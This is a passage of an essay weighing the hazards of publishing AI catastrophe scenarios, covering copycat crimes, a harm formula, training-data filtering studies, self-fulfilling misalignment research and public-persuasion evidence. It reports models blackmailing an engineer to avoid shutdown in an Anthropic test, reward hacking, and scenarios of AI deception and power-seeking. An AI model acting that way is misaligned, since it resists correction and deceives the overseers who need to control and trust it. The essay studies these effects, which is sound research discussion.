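The warnings were also partly wrong. Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a television appearance in November 1997 in which William Cohen, the US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and greatly exaggerated what that much anthrax could do to Washington. Leitenberg found similar exaggeration in official exercises. Bain and Cirincione report that one exercise in 2001 assumed each person with smallpox would infect ten others, about three times the historical average. False claims that a weapon was easy to make attracted al-Qaeda to one it could not make. Such claims are not information hazards in Bostrom's sense, even if they attract the same people as true ones.

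By his own account, al-Zawahiri was drawn to the claim that the weapons were easy to make. Someone who argues that a superintelligence might engineer a pandemic is claiming nearly the opposite, that it would take abilities people don't have. This should make the remark less tempting to a human attacker, though the speaker could undo that by adding, for effect, that any competent student could do it too.

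### Copycats after the Tylenol poisonings

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol, a common painkiller, laced with cyanide. TIME reports 270 incidents of product tampering over the following month, from pins in Halloween sweets to a poisoned painkiller of another brand. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence* attributes that count to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol* gives almost two hundred incidents in two months. The incidents needed no new technology. Anyone could have tampered with medicine on an open shelf for years beforehand, but Nonlinear notes that the crimes came in a rush once the news had spread.

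To some extent, the idea was the only thing missing in this case, but the counts include more than copycat poisonings. Lance reports in *Product Tampering*, an FBI bulletin article, that the FDA dealt with nearly 1,700 cases in 1986, including hoaxes, and that complaints and suspected tamperings rose thirteenfold. He adds that people who threaten to tamper with a product rarely do it. Poisoned medicine and food had killed 12 people since 1982, presumably including the seven in Chicago.

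Public alarm also leads people to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored. A shopper who might once have thrown away an odd-looking capsule now calls the police. According to Crime Library, the forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz compared tampering complaints with news coverage after another fatal poisoning in 1986 and found a correlation. Publicity could have caused this by inspiring criminals or by making everyone else look harder. There is good evidence that news of the murders led some people to imitate them, but very little about how many.

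Research on the reporting of suicides gives a better estimate of what happens when the press names a method. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* cites a meta-analysis that pooled 31 comparisons of suicide rates before and after media reports. Suicides rose by 13 per cent after extensive coverage. Where the reports gave the method, suicides by that method rose by 30 per cent. Part of that 30 per cent rise may come from people who would otherwise have killed themselves by another method, rather than from additional deaths. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper on a rare kind of family killing, calls suicide the best-established imitation effect and treats the research on copycat killings as a separate body of evidence. It also cites work showing that reports about people who coped with a crisis are associated with fewer suicides.

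These findings are the best reason to take attention hazards seriously, but they only partly apply to AI scenarios. Tampering and suicide are both within almost anyone's reach, and the news coverage of both described real events. A writer who speculates that an AI might release a pathogen is describing something that nobody has done and very few people could attempt.

### Flyorov and the missing articles

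Saying nothing can draw attention too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, was serving in the Red Army when he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and had classified their work, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short article on his birthday, adds that he was recalled from the front in 1943, once Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

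The idea of an atomic bomb had reached the Soviet leadership before Flyorov wrote, though people sometimes tell this story as though the silence had started the Soviet programme. In a letter to the People's Commissar of Defence dated February 1941, the scientist V.A. Maslov made what the archive calls a final attempt to get a military nuclear programme going, against strong criticism from leading physicists in Moscow (Maslov, 1941). Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that intelligence reports from shortly after the German invasion of June 1941 brought about the change of mind. Until then, they write, the assumption had been that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future, but the reports of large British and American efforts suggested otherwise.

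There is good evidence that one expert reader inferred a secret from silence, but only weak evidence that the silence made much difference to what the Soviet Union did. Maslov had already supplied the idea. The leadership lacked a reason to believe it would work, and the news that two rich countries were spending heavily on it gave them a very good one. Bostrom's point that people work harder once they know something can be done fits this case better than the usual lesson about secrecy.

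Flyorov could draw his conclusion because physicists who had been publishing stopped. A campaigner who has never described a weapon reveals nothing by still not describing one. Turner revealed slightly more when he said in the 2023 forum thread that he had plans in mind that people could carry out, though only that such plans might exist. If every biologist who warned about AI suddenly stopped talking about one kind of organism, a specialist might well notice.

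We know about all of these cases either by accident or because they make good stories. The memo surfaced because a thief sold a computer to a journalist. Nonlinear summarises the same worry about the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something publicises it. Articles on the effect repeat about ten examples, and no one can count the suppressions that worked, because nobody hears of them. We also can't count the attackers who heard a warning and did not act on it, or who never got an idea because somebody kept quiet.

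### A formula for the added harm

Without good data, one can at least set out what the harm depends on. A rough formula for the expected harm from publishing a piece of information is

*added harm = p × s × D*

where *p* is the chance that it reaches a capable attacker who would not otherwise have had it, *s* is the increase in that attacker's chance of success, and *D* is the damage if he succeeds. Here it is worked through for a general mention, such as "an AI could engineer a pandemic", and for a technical detail that helps someone to do it. The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between the columns means anything.

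| | General mention | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|
| *p*: reaches a capable attacker who lacked it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| *s*: rise in his chance of success | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 100 |
| *D*: deaths if he succeeds | 1 million | 1 million |
| Expected added deaths | 0.1 | 20 |

The general mention has a smaller *p* because almost every capable attacker has heard of engineered pandemics, while far fewer know any particular detail. It also has a smaller *s* because an attacker with only the idea still needs everything else. In this example the detail causes two hundred times as much expected harm. A hundred campaigners repeating the general phrase would together cause at most half as much as the detail, and probably less because their audiences overlap.

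The expected harm is higher for product tampering. National news of the Tylenol murders was nearly certain to reach someone who would copy them, so *p* was close to 1. The crime took almost no skill, so *s* might have been a half, and *D* was perhaps one death. The idea alone could therefore cause half a death on average, five times the figure for the general mention of a pandemic, even though a pandemic would kill far more people. Naming a method is dangerous when the method is easy, and the methods in the extinction argument are extremely hard.

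The formula leaves out what the attacker would have done otherwise. If he gives up a plan to shoot people and spends five years failing in a makeshift laboratory, naming the method has saved lives. Nobody should count on that, because the worry is the rare attacker who succeeds. But *D* should still be the difference in harm between the two plans, and for many attackers that difference is smaller than it looks.

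The formula also counts only the harm from speaking. One of the posts that Nonlinear summarises proposes judging a public statement by how much it raises humanity's chance of survival through better preparation, minus how much it raises the risk from attackers it informs. A tenth of an expected death would be worth accepting for a warning that made governments noticeably more careful, but not for one that changed nobody's mind.

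### Making an idea common years early

Many dangerous ideas will come out eventually whatever any one writer does, so publication often does harm by making them known sooner. Bakerlee and Alexanian give an example, which they call contrived. Suppose a new weapon design accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and will become widely known in ten years if nobody mentions it. The world would then be exposed to it for 20 of the 30 years. If someone publishes it today, the world is exposed for all 30. If risk grows in proportion to time, the design's contribution rises by half, from 5 per cent of the original total to 7.5 per cent.

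They describe the result as an extra 2.5 percentage points on the total risk of a catastrophe. This is a mistake, because the 5 per cent was a share of the risk, not a probability of catastrophe. The total risk rises by 2.5 per cent of itself. If it had been 4 per cent over the 30 years (another invented number), it would become 4.1 per cent, an extra chance of one in a thousand. That is still a large increase for a single publication, so their conclusion holds.

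Their example ignores the defenders, who would also have ten more years to prepare. Bakerlee and Alexanian think the extra time would help defenders less than one might hope. Software companies can usually patch a reported weakness, but a biological weakness is often vastly harder to fix. Many of the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and vaccines that can be adapted quickly, also work against a wide range of threats, so people can build them without knowing about a particular design. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that telling a few people who could develop a countermeasure may sometimes be right.

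The example is about a novel design. It is not a reason to avoid naming a category that has been common knowledge for decades, because naming it cannot make people discover it any sooner.

### The reply that everyone already knows

Critics of caution make this point more broadly. Films have long depicted engineered plagues and nuclear war, and a chatbot will readily list them for anyone who asks how AI might kill people. Nonlinear has collected several such arguments. One is that discussing public knowledge is no longer hazardous, and another is that the world may already be so saturated with dangerous information that a little more hardly matters. A third is that an idea an outsider came up with in a day is probably obvious to specialists. Many people who warn about AI are outsiders to biology, since they tend to know more about computers than about diseases.

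Some of the detail may also be less secret than it used to be. In research that CTC Sentinel published in July 2026, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 AI models on questions about weapons of mass destruction. According to CTC Sentinel's summary, 15 of the models gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave real help with making or planning a mass-casualty attack. An essay that only names a category of method looks harmless by comparison.

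The saturation argument goes too far, though, because information can be public without many people having noticed it. The notes from Nonlinear warn against assuming that something is widely known just because you know it or because it's technically available to everyone. They also quote Lewis's point that a writer who is unsure can always publish a secret later but can't make a published one secret again.

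Bakerlee and Alexanian are comfortable discussing well-known facts but careful about amplifying public facts that are obscure. They think it is fine to mention that some companies selling synthetic DNA don't screen their orders properly, which newspapers have reported, but that a list of those companies would be a hazard. They also think it is fairly safe to discuss an imaginary respiratory virus that kills 99 per cent of the people it infects, as long as nobody speculates about the biology that would make it possible. They worry enough about information hazards to have written rules on them, and those rules allow more detail than the phrase "an engineered pandemic", so a writer on AI who withholds that phrase for fear of helping attackers is being stricter than they are.

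Bostrom's attention hazard is harder to dismiss when experts keep returning to the same weapon. An attacker may take scientists' choice of weapon as expert advice, while a film's choice carries less weight because everyone knows the writers made it for drama. Thirty years ago, this would have been a reason for caution about naming engineered pandemics. So many governments, newspapers and AI researchers now put them at or near the top of their lists of threats that one more mention can hardly make them more prominent. A mention could matter much more for a method that few people discuss. The safest example to give is therefore the most familiar one, which is a drawback for campaigners because sceptics have already heard it.

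If chatbots can supply the technical knowledge, publishing a detail adds less than it used to, but an attacker who has only the idea can get further. The spread of capable chatbots therefore does not settle the argument in favour of openness either. In the table above, *s* would fall for the technical detail and rise for the general mention. If *s* for the general mention rose tenfold, its expected harm would go from 0.1 deaths to 1. Bergen thinks that AI and synthetic biology may well lower the barriers that defeated Aum Shinrikyo, though he notes that making entirely new viruses is still highly complex and requires special laboratories. The clearest sign he gives of terrorists using these tools comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but none of that work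 involved weapons of mass destruction.

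## Could describing attacks help the AI itself?

Chatbots can help human attackers because they were trained on text that people published. Anything campaigners publish about how AI might kill everyone is therefore likely to end up in the training data of later systems. Those systems might learn a method they would not have come up with themselves. Training on many stories about hostile machines might also make them more likely to behave that way, even if they learned nothing useful for an attack from the stories.

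### Learning a method

The usual reply to the worry that describing methods of attack could help an AI is that a superintelligence could think of better ones unaided. It would also have read everything else, so removing one essay would not keep a familiar idea from it.

This argument is convincing for a superintelligence but not for the systems that come before it. An AI might be able to carry out a published method that it could not have devised, just as many people can follow recipes they could not have invented. Such a system could gain from an obscure technical detail, and it is more likely than any particular human attacker to come across one, because developers train models on much of the public web.

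Developers could try to keep such details out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They focused on human misuse, especially of models that anyone can download and retrain, but their results also bear on what an AI could learn for itself.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. One model got the text unfiltered. For the others, they used a list of keywords to find documents containing at least two suspicious terms. The stricter filter removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in the final stage. In the looser version, a second program checked the documents removed from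 the final stage and put back those it judged harmless.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but tends to go with dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, when guessing should score 25, so they discarded the questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which a model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The filtered models also withstood retraining on some 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards had been added afterwards.

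These models were small and well behind commercial ones, and a multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts, not the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good retraining material than to pay for the computing. They hoped that planting false biology in the training data would work even better than filtering, but it often raised the models' scores instead.

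The filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, and this is the most important limit of filtering for an AI that might act on its own. An AI that can search the web could therefore find and use a published method even if its developer had kept the page out of training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little for a human attacker in that case, since he could have run the same search, but this doesn't apply when the AI itself is looking for a method. Filtering could keep a technical detail from a fairly weak AI with no web access, but for most other systems it matters more whether anyone has published the detail.

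### Learning a role

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for facts than for behaviour. A precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, so a developer can remove it. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. Other teams had also found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models that had seen it. Perhaps a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. This conjecture is relevant to the worry that stories about hostile AI produce hostile AI.

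Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, described that worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). A language model learns by predicting text. If most of its training text about powerful AI describes scheming and betrayal, a model cast as a powerful AI may predict scheming as its next step. When a model acts on its own output, predicting an action is much the same as taking it. Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment. He wanted AI companies to measure the effect and, if it proved strong, to act quickly.

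Turner did not want campaigners to stop talking. Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, asked him to make this clear, and Turner added a note that people should intervene in how companies train AI, not in human conversation. He also doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of words of other text. Martin Randall, another reader, argued that if ordinary human writing can produce a misaligned AI, people need to know that, and they can't find out unless somebody discusses misaligned AI. He thought silence would have been right only if all other human writing were perfectly safe, which *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already ruled out.

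AI Futures Project had a stake in the question, since critics were saying that its scenario *AI 2027* might help to cause what it described. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that reading text is only the first phase of training. Developers then reward a model for being helpful and honest, and for succeeding at difficult tasks, and the group expects these later phases to do more to shape an AI's goals. Anthropic's model Claude mostly behaves like the polite assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator. It also seems to share the company's interest in animal welfare, which most internet text does not.

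The group also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude constantly did this, and another on documents reporting that it never did. The first copy was more likely to cheat on a difficult task, but the extra cheating mostly disappeared after any later training that addressed behaviour. The AI Futures Project called one more story "a drop in the ocean" and concluded that the effect is real but needs very prominent documents and little later training.

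### What happened when researchers changed the stories

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea from the beginning of training. They used models of the same size as O'Brien's and changed only what the training text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI along with stories about malevolent non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the main training data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems in difficult situations chose to deceive people or seize power, while in the other's, AI systems in the same situations considered doing so and decided against it.

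Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios based on well-known works on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In each one, the misaligned option would help an AI reach almost any goal. The invented documents covered about two thirds of the scenarios, and the rest tested whether any effect carried over to situations the models had not read about.

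| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The hostile documents had surprisingly little effect. They raised the rate at which the model picked the misaligned option by six points, to 51 per cent, on the scenarios they covered, and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would pick that option half the time. Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens of hostile text, equivalent to nearly 800,000 essays of 5,000 words, at roughly 7,000 tokens each. This supports the AI Futures Project's view of the harm that any one writer could do.

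The fall from 45 to 31 per cent when they removed discussion of AI is better evidence for Turner's worry, because it shows an effect of text that people really wrote. But the filter took out news, research and technical discussion as well as science fiction, so we can't tell which of them was responsible. The filtered model also scored higher than the unfiltered one on tests of traits such as narcissism and manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues think this is because it had learned little about how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance.

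Much of the benefit from the good examples survived later training. The researchers gave all four models the same further training in conversation and safety, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option only 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on hostile documents also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can correct a fault more easily when it is obvious. Hostile documents did have a lasting effect in another version of the experiment, which introduced them only towards the end of the model's initial training.

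Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were simple. Their models were too weak to act on anything, so the researchers could measure only which option a model picked in a one-line choice. Because of cost, they trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs. Their safety training dealt mostly with misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, and not with deception or power-seeking. Commercial developers use much more extensive methods.

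The scenarios in these experiments are about deceiving people, gaining power and avoiding shutdown, not about weapons. So answering "how would AI kill us?" with a story like Sable's, which is of little use to human attackers, still produces just the kind of story that Turner worries about. Leaving out the method doesn't help, since even "it would find a way" describes an AI that wants to kill people.

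### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in an invented test scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), an Anthropic study, traced this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations and did not prepare the model to act on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave, "most likely" from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

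The public version was blunter. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company attributing the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, omits the word "likely".

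Kutasov and colleagues did show that training on better stories helps. They trained a model on fiction about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate test on a smaller model, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through later reward-based training. These results agree with those of Tice and colleagues, who used much less capable models.

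But they did not describe training a model without the hostile stories, which would have directly tested whether those stories caused the blackmail. A remedy could work even if the stories were not the cause. They also trained a model on conversations in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This remedy did not involve stories about AI, yet it reduced the misbehaviour to about zero. A general lack of moral training would explain that result at least as well as too much science fiction would. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner himself calling self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical". Anthropic's results make it less hypothetical, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from fiction, let alone from essays about extinction.

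### Good examples, filters and exclusion markers

Adding good examples looks like the best remedy so far. It was more effective than filtering in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and it lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average. A developer does not have to start training again, because adding the documents in only the last 1 per cent of initial training gave a final rate of about 15 per cent, against 13 per cent when they were included throughout. It is less clear which examples to use. Tice and colleagues got poor results from general fiction with kindly AI characters, while Kutasov and colleagues found fiction useful but could not tell which features of it mattered.

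Filtering out stories about misaligned AI has a serious drawback, because an AI that knew nothing about how AI can go wrong would be less help to researchers trying to prevent it. Tice and colleagues would still consider removing some particularly harmful material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Such material could both teach an AI methods and influence its behaviour, and it might be more useful to a fairly weak AI than anything about weapons.

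Checking documents one at a time may not be enough either. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans explains that models can combine examples that each look harmless and infer a much broader character from them. He also warns that common remedies, including diluting bad data with good, may hide misalignment without removing it. If so, a low score on a test like Tice's would be less reassuring.

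A writer can also ask developers to leave a page out of training by pasting in a canary string, a long unique code that developers can search for. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated programs should not collect. Both methods work only if the people gathering the data choose to respect them and do so carefully, and neither covers quotes or summaries of the text published elsewhere.

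There is little public evidence that developers honour these markers, and at least one marker is known to have failed. BIG-bench, a large set of test questions for language models, has a canary string in its files because a model that had seen the questions in training would get misleadingly high scores. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had inadvertently got into the training data. One accident doesn't show that developers ignore such requests, and they may have become more careful since, but outsiders can't easily check. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Adding a marker takes a writer almost no effort, so it is worth doing for a story about a hostile AI, but nobody should publish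 a dangerous technical detail trusting a marker to keep it out of training.

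## Do concrete scenarios convince people?

Describing a method is worth the risk only if the description changes minds, and many people who worry about AI assume that it would. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum struggled to feel any urgency about AI without being able to picture a catastrophe, and thought many others had the same trouble. The contributor asked for stories of about 500 words, vivid enough for a journalist to use in *The New York Times* or on Fox News. Each story had to explain what the AI was for, how its behaviour went wrong, how it physically killed people, and why even careful designers might not have foreseen it. The AI had to be powerful but limited, so that people who doubt AGI could take the story seriously.

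Someone replied that this was the wrong thing to work out, because most of the risk probably lies in catastrophes that wouldn't make a clear story. Both views could be right, since a story might persuade a newspaper's readers while giving them a poor idea of what is likely to happen.

### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them. It is a mistake because whenever both events happen, that one happens too.

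In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent without the invasion and 0.47 per cent with it, more than three times as high, even though adding the invasion can only make the outcome less likely.

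The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations, and an event with a reason is easier to imagine. A scenario about AI supplies reasons at every step. A reader who found each step believable might come away thinking the whole story probable. But if it has five independent details, each 80 per cent likely, its chance of coming true is only about 33 per cent, by the same multiplication that gave 11 per cent for a story with ten. (Other stories can end the same way, so the ending is more likely than any one of them.)

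Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the Sable story, argued in *Burdensome Details* that the forecasters in the Istanbul experiment should have been wary of the word "and", and should have cut their estimates by at least a factor of four because of it.

In the forecasters' defence, nobody in Istanbul saw both descriptions, so no individual contradicted himself. Those who read about Poland learned of a possible cause that the others may not have considered, and someone who had overlooked it would be right to raise his estimate. Similarly, a reader who assumes that a computer program could never affect the physical world may learn something from a story in which a program pays people to work for it. But a vivid detail that teaches her nothing could also raise her estimate, and she may not notice the difference.

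Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for showing that something is feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way of judging how probable it is. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second question, which can't be right because the men it describes are all included in the first. When other students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, only 31 per cent made this mistake. A writer could similarly ask readers to judge each step of a scenario before they judge the whole, though a story about superintelligence is much harder to break down than a health survey.

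### Listing several routes

A list of possible causes can also raise people's estimates, even when it adds no information. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler called this "unpacking". People think that a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. People might take the mention of heart disease as a hint that it is common, so Tversky and Koehler also tried a question that gave no such hint. They asked each person what share of couples had as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

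A classification of extinction routes like Critch and Tsimerman's could therefore make extinction seem more likely without giving readers any new evidence. People also lower their estimate of an event's probability when someone breaks the alternatives to it into specific cases, so a sceptic could make extinction seem less likely by listing all the ways humanity might stay in control.

Unpacking is not always misleading. Someone who hears only "AI could kill everyone" may think of killer robots and forget about pandemics, and a list would correct that. Researchers can check estimates for causes of death against records to see which wording gives the more accurate answer, but they can't do that for human extinction.

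### How far warnings about AI move people

The largest experiments are the three online studies in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these texts in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. A control group read nothing.

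The headlines about existential risk produced small increases in people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely throughout. This counts against the common objection that talking about extinction distracts people from immediate harms.

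*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a rougher poll of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Most participants read one of several arguments for AI risk, and their estimates of the chance of extinction or something close to it rose by about 1.3 per cent on average. In the main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest kept it the same. Participants also rated a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, as the third most compelling of the eleven. Asking an audience whether a scenario was compelling may therefore be a poor way to measure its effect.

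In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. The sample is small, but it suggests a problem for detailed scenarios in particular, because a more specific scenario contains more to criticise. Most experiments show people a warning that nobody answers, whereas a published scenario soon attracts critics, as Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example did.

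Studies with weaker designs have found larger changes. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at Soares's book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

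These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their starting estimate was ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The survey had no control group, and some may have felt they should agree with the speaker. The event also mixed argument with discussion, so the survey can't show what any single part contributed.

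Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI, the question closest to the extinction argument. The researchers also asked different questions before and after the reading on safety testing and loss of control, which could account for some of the change or hide it.

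The figures are highest when people report their own reactions. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 per cent of respondents said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. At Harvard, only a third of people chose a higher estimate after an hour. The audiences and materials differed, but it is easier to tell a researcher that you feel more concerned than to change your answer when asked the same question again.

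None of these researchers checked whether the change lasted. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment the blogger Scott Alexander ran on his readers. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that more than 3,000 people read either one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay, depending on their date of birth. The AI essays raised concern by half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two thirds of that increase remained a month later. The four essays did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. By one commenter's count, about a third of the participants didn't return for the second survey, and most of the readers already knew the subject fairly well, so the result may not hold for the general public.

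### Whether the detail helps

None of these studies compared a warning that AI could kill everyone with the same warning plus a specific story of how. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a 2023 study of American and Dutch audiences, found that media items raised awareness of the danger but left the effect of narratives to later research.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the closest comparison, an experiment led by Tabi Ward for her honours thesis. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one of several AI risks, including deepfakes and the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim and the others described the scale of the problem with statistics. All of the stories raised concern, and those with a single victim raised it slightly more. The difference was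 0.06 on the researchers' measure, with a standard error of 0.03, so it was only just distinguishable from zero.

Ward's team attributes the difference to vividness, although one of their captions reverses the vividness result. The most compelling story was about a hypothetical victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That is mildly encouraging for people who want to write scenarios, but the detail that helped was about the victim. The team did not test whether leaving out the kind of weapon would have made readers less concerned.

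Other kinds of detail may not help. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports a March 2024 survey in which people read that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given 2026 or 2030 were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. The survey was about job loss, which is much easier to imagine than human extinction.

This would not be difficult to test directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning that describes a method in broad terms, the same warning without the method, or an unrelated text of the same length, and survey them again a month later.

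### Large audiences

Sales and viewing figures show how many people came across a scenario, but not how many changed their minds. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, which introduces the video based on the Sable story, notes that the book the story comes from was a *New York Times* bestseller. The presenter says he felt more worried after reading it, but he had already made videos about the dangers of AI. In the video, a congressman, a former adviser to Donald Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel react to the book's claims in very different ways.

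The evidence for *AI 2027* is similar. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that the scenario had "made a lot of people around me think", but this comes from someone who liked it enough to comment.

Many people also believe AI could kill humanity without knowing how it would. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and only 6 per cent named it as one of their two most important issues. A more detailed scenario might make some of these voters care more, but they do not need one to be convinced.

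People who reject the extinction argument often do so for reasons that describing a method wouldn't address. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at people who disagreed with a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of these, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others thought that different threats were more urgent, that AI was not yet dangerous, or that people would keep it under control. A story about an engineered pandemic might persuade some of the 23.4 per cent, but it wouldn't answer the objection that people will keep AI under control.

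### When a story sounds like science fiction

A concrete story can also make the danger harder to believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that *AI 2027* won media attention but "feels" unrealistic to the public, because people have little intuition for the exponential growth it describes. They also think films such as *The Terminator* give audiences a familiar way to picture an AI takeover but make it seem like fiction. They did not test readers' reactions to *AI 2027*, so their explanation of why people might dismiss it is a reasonable guess.

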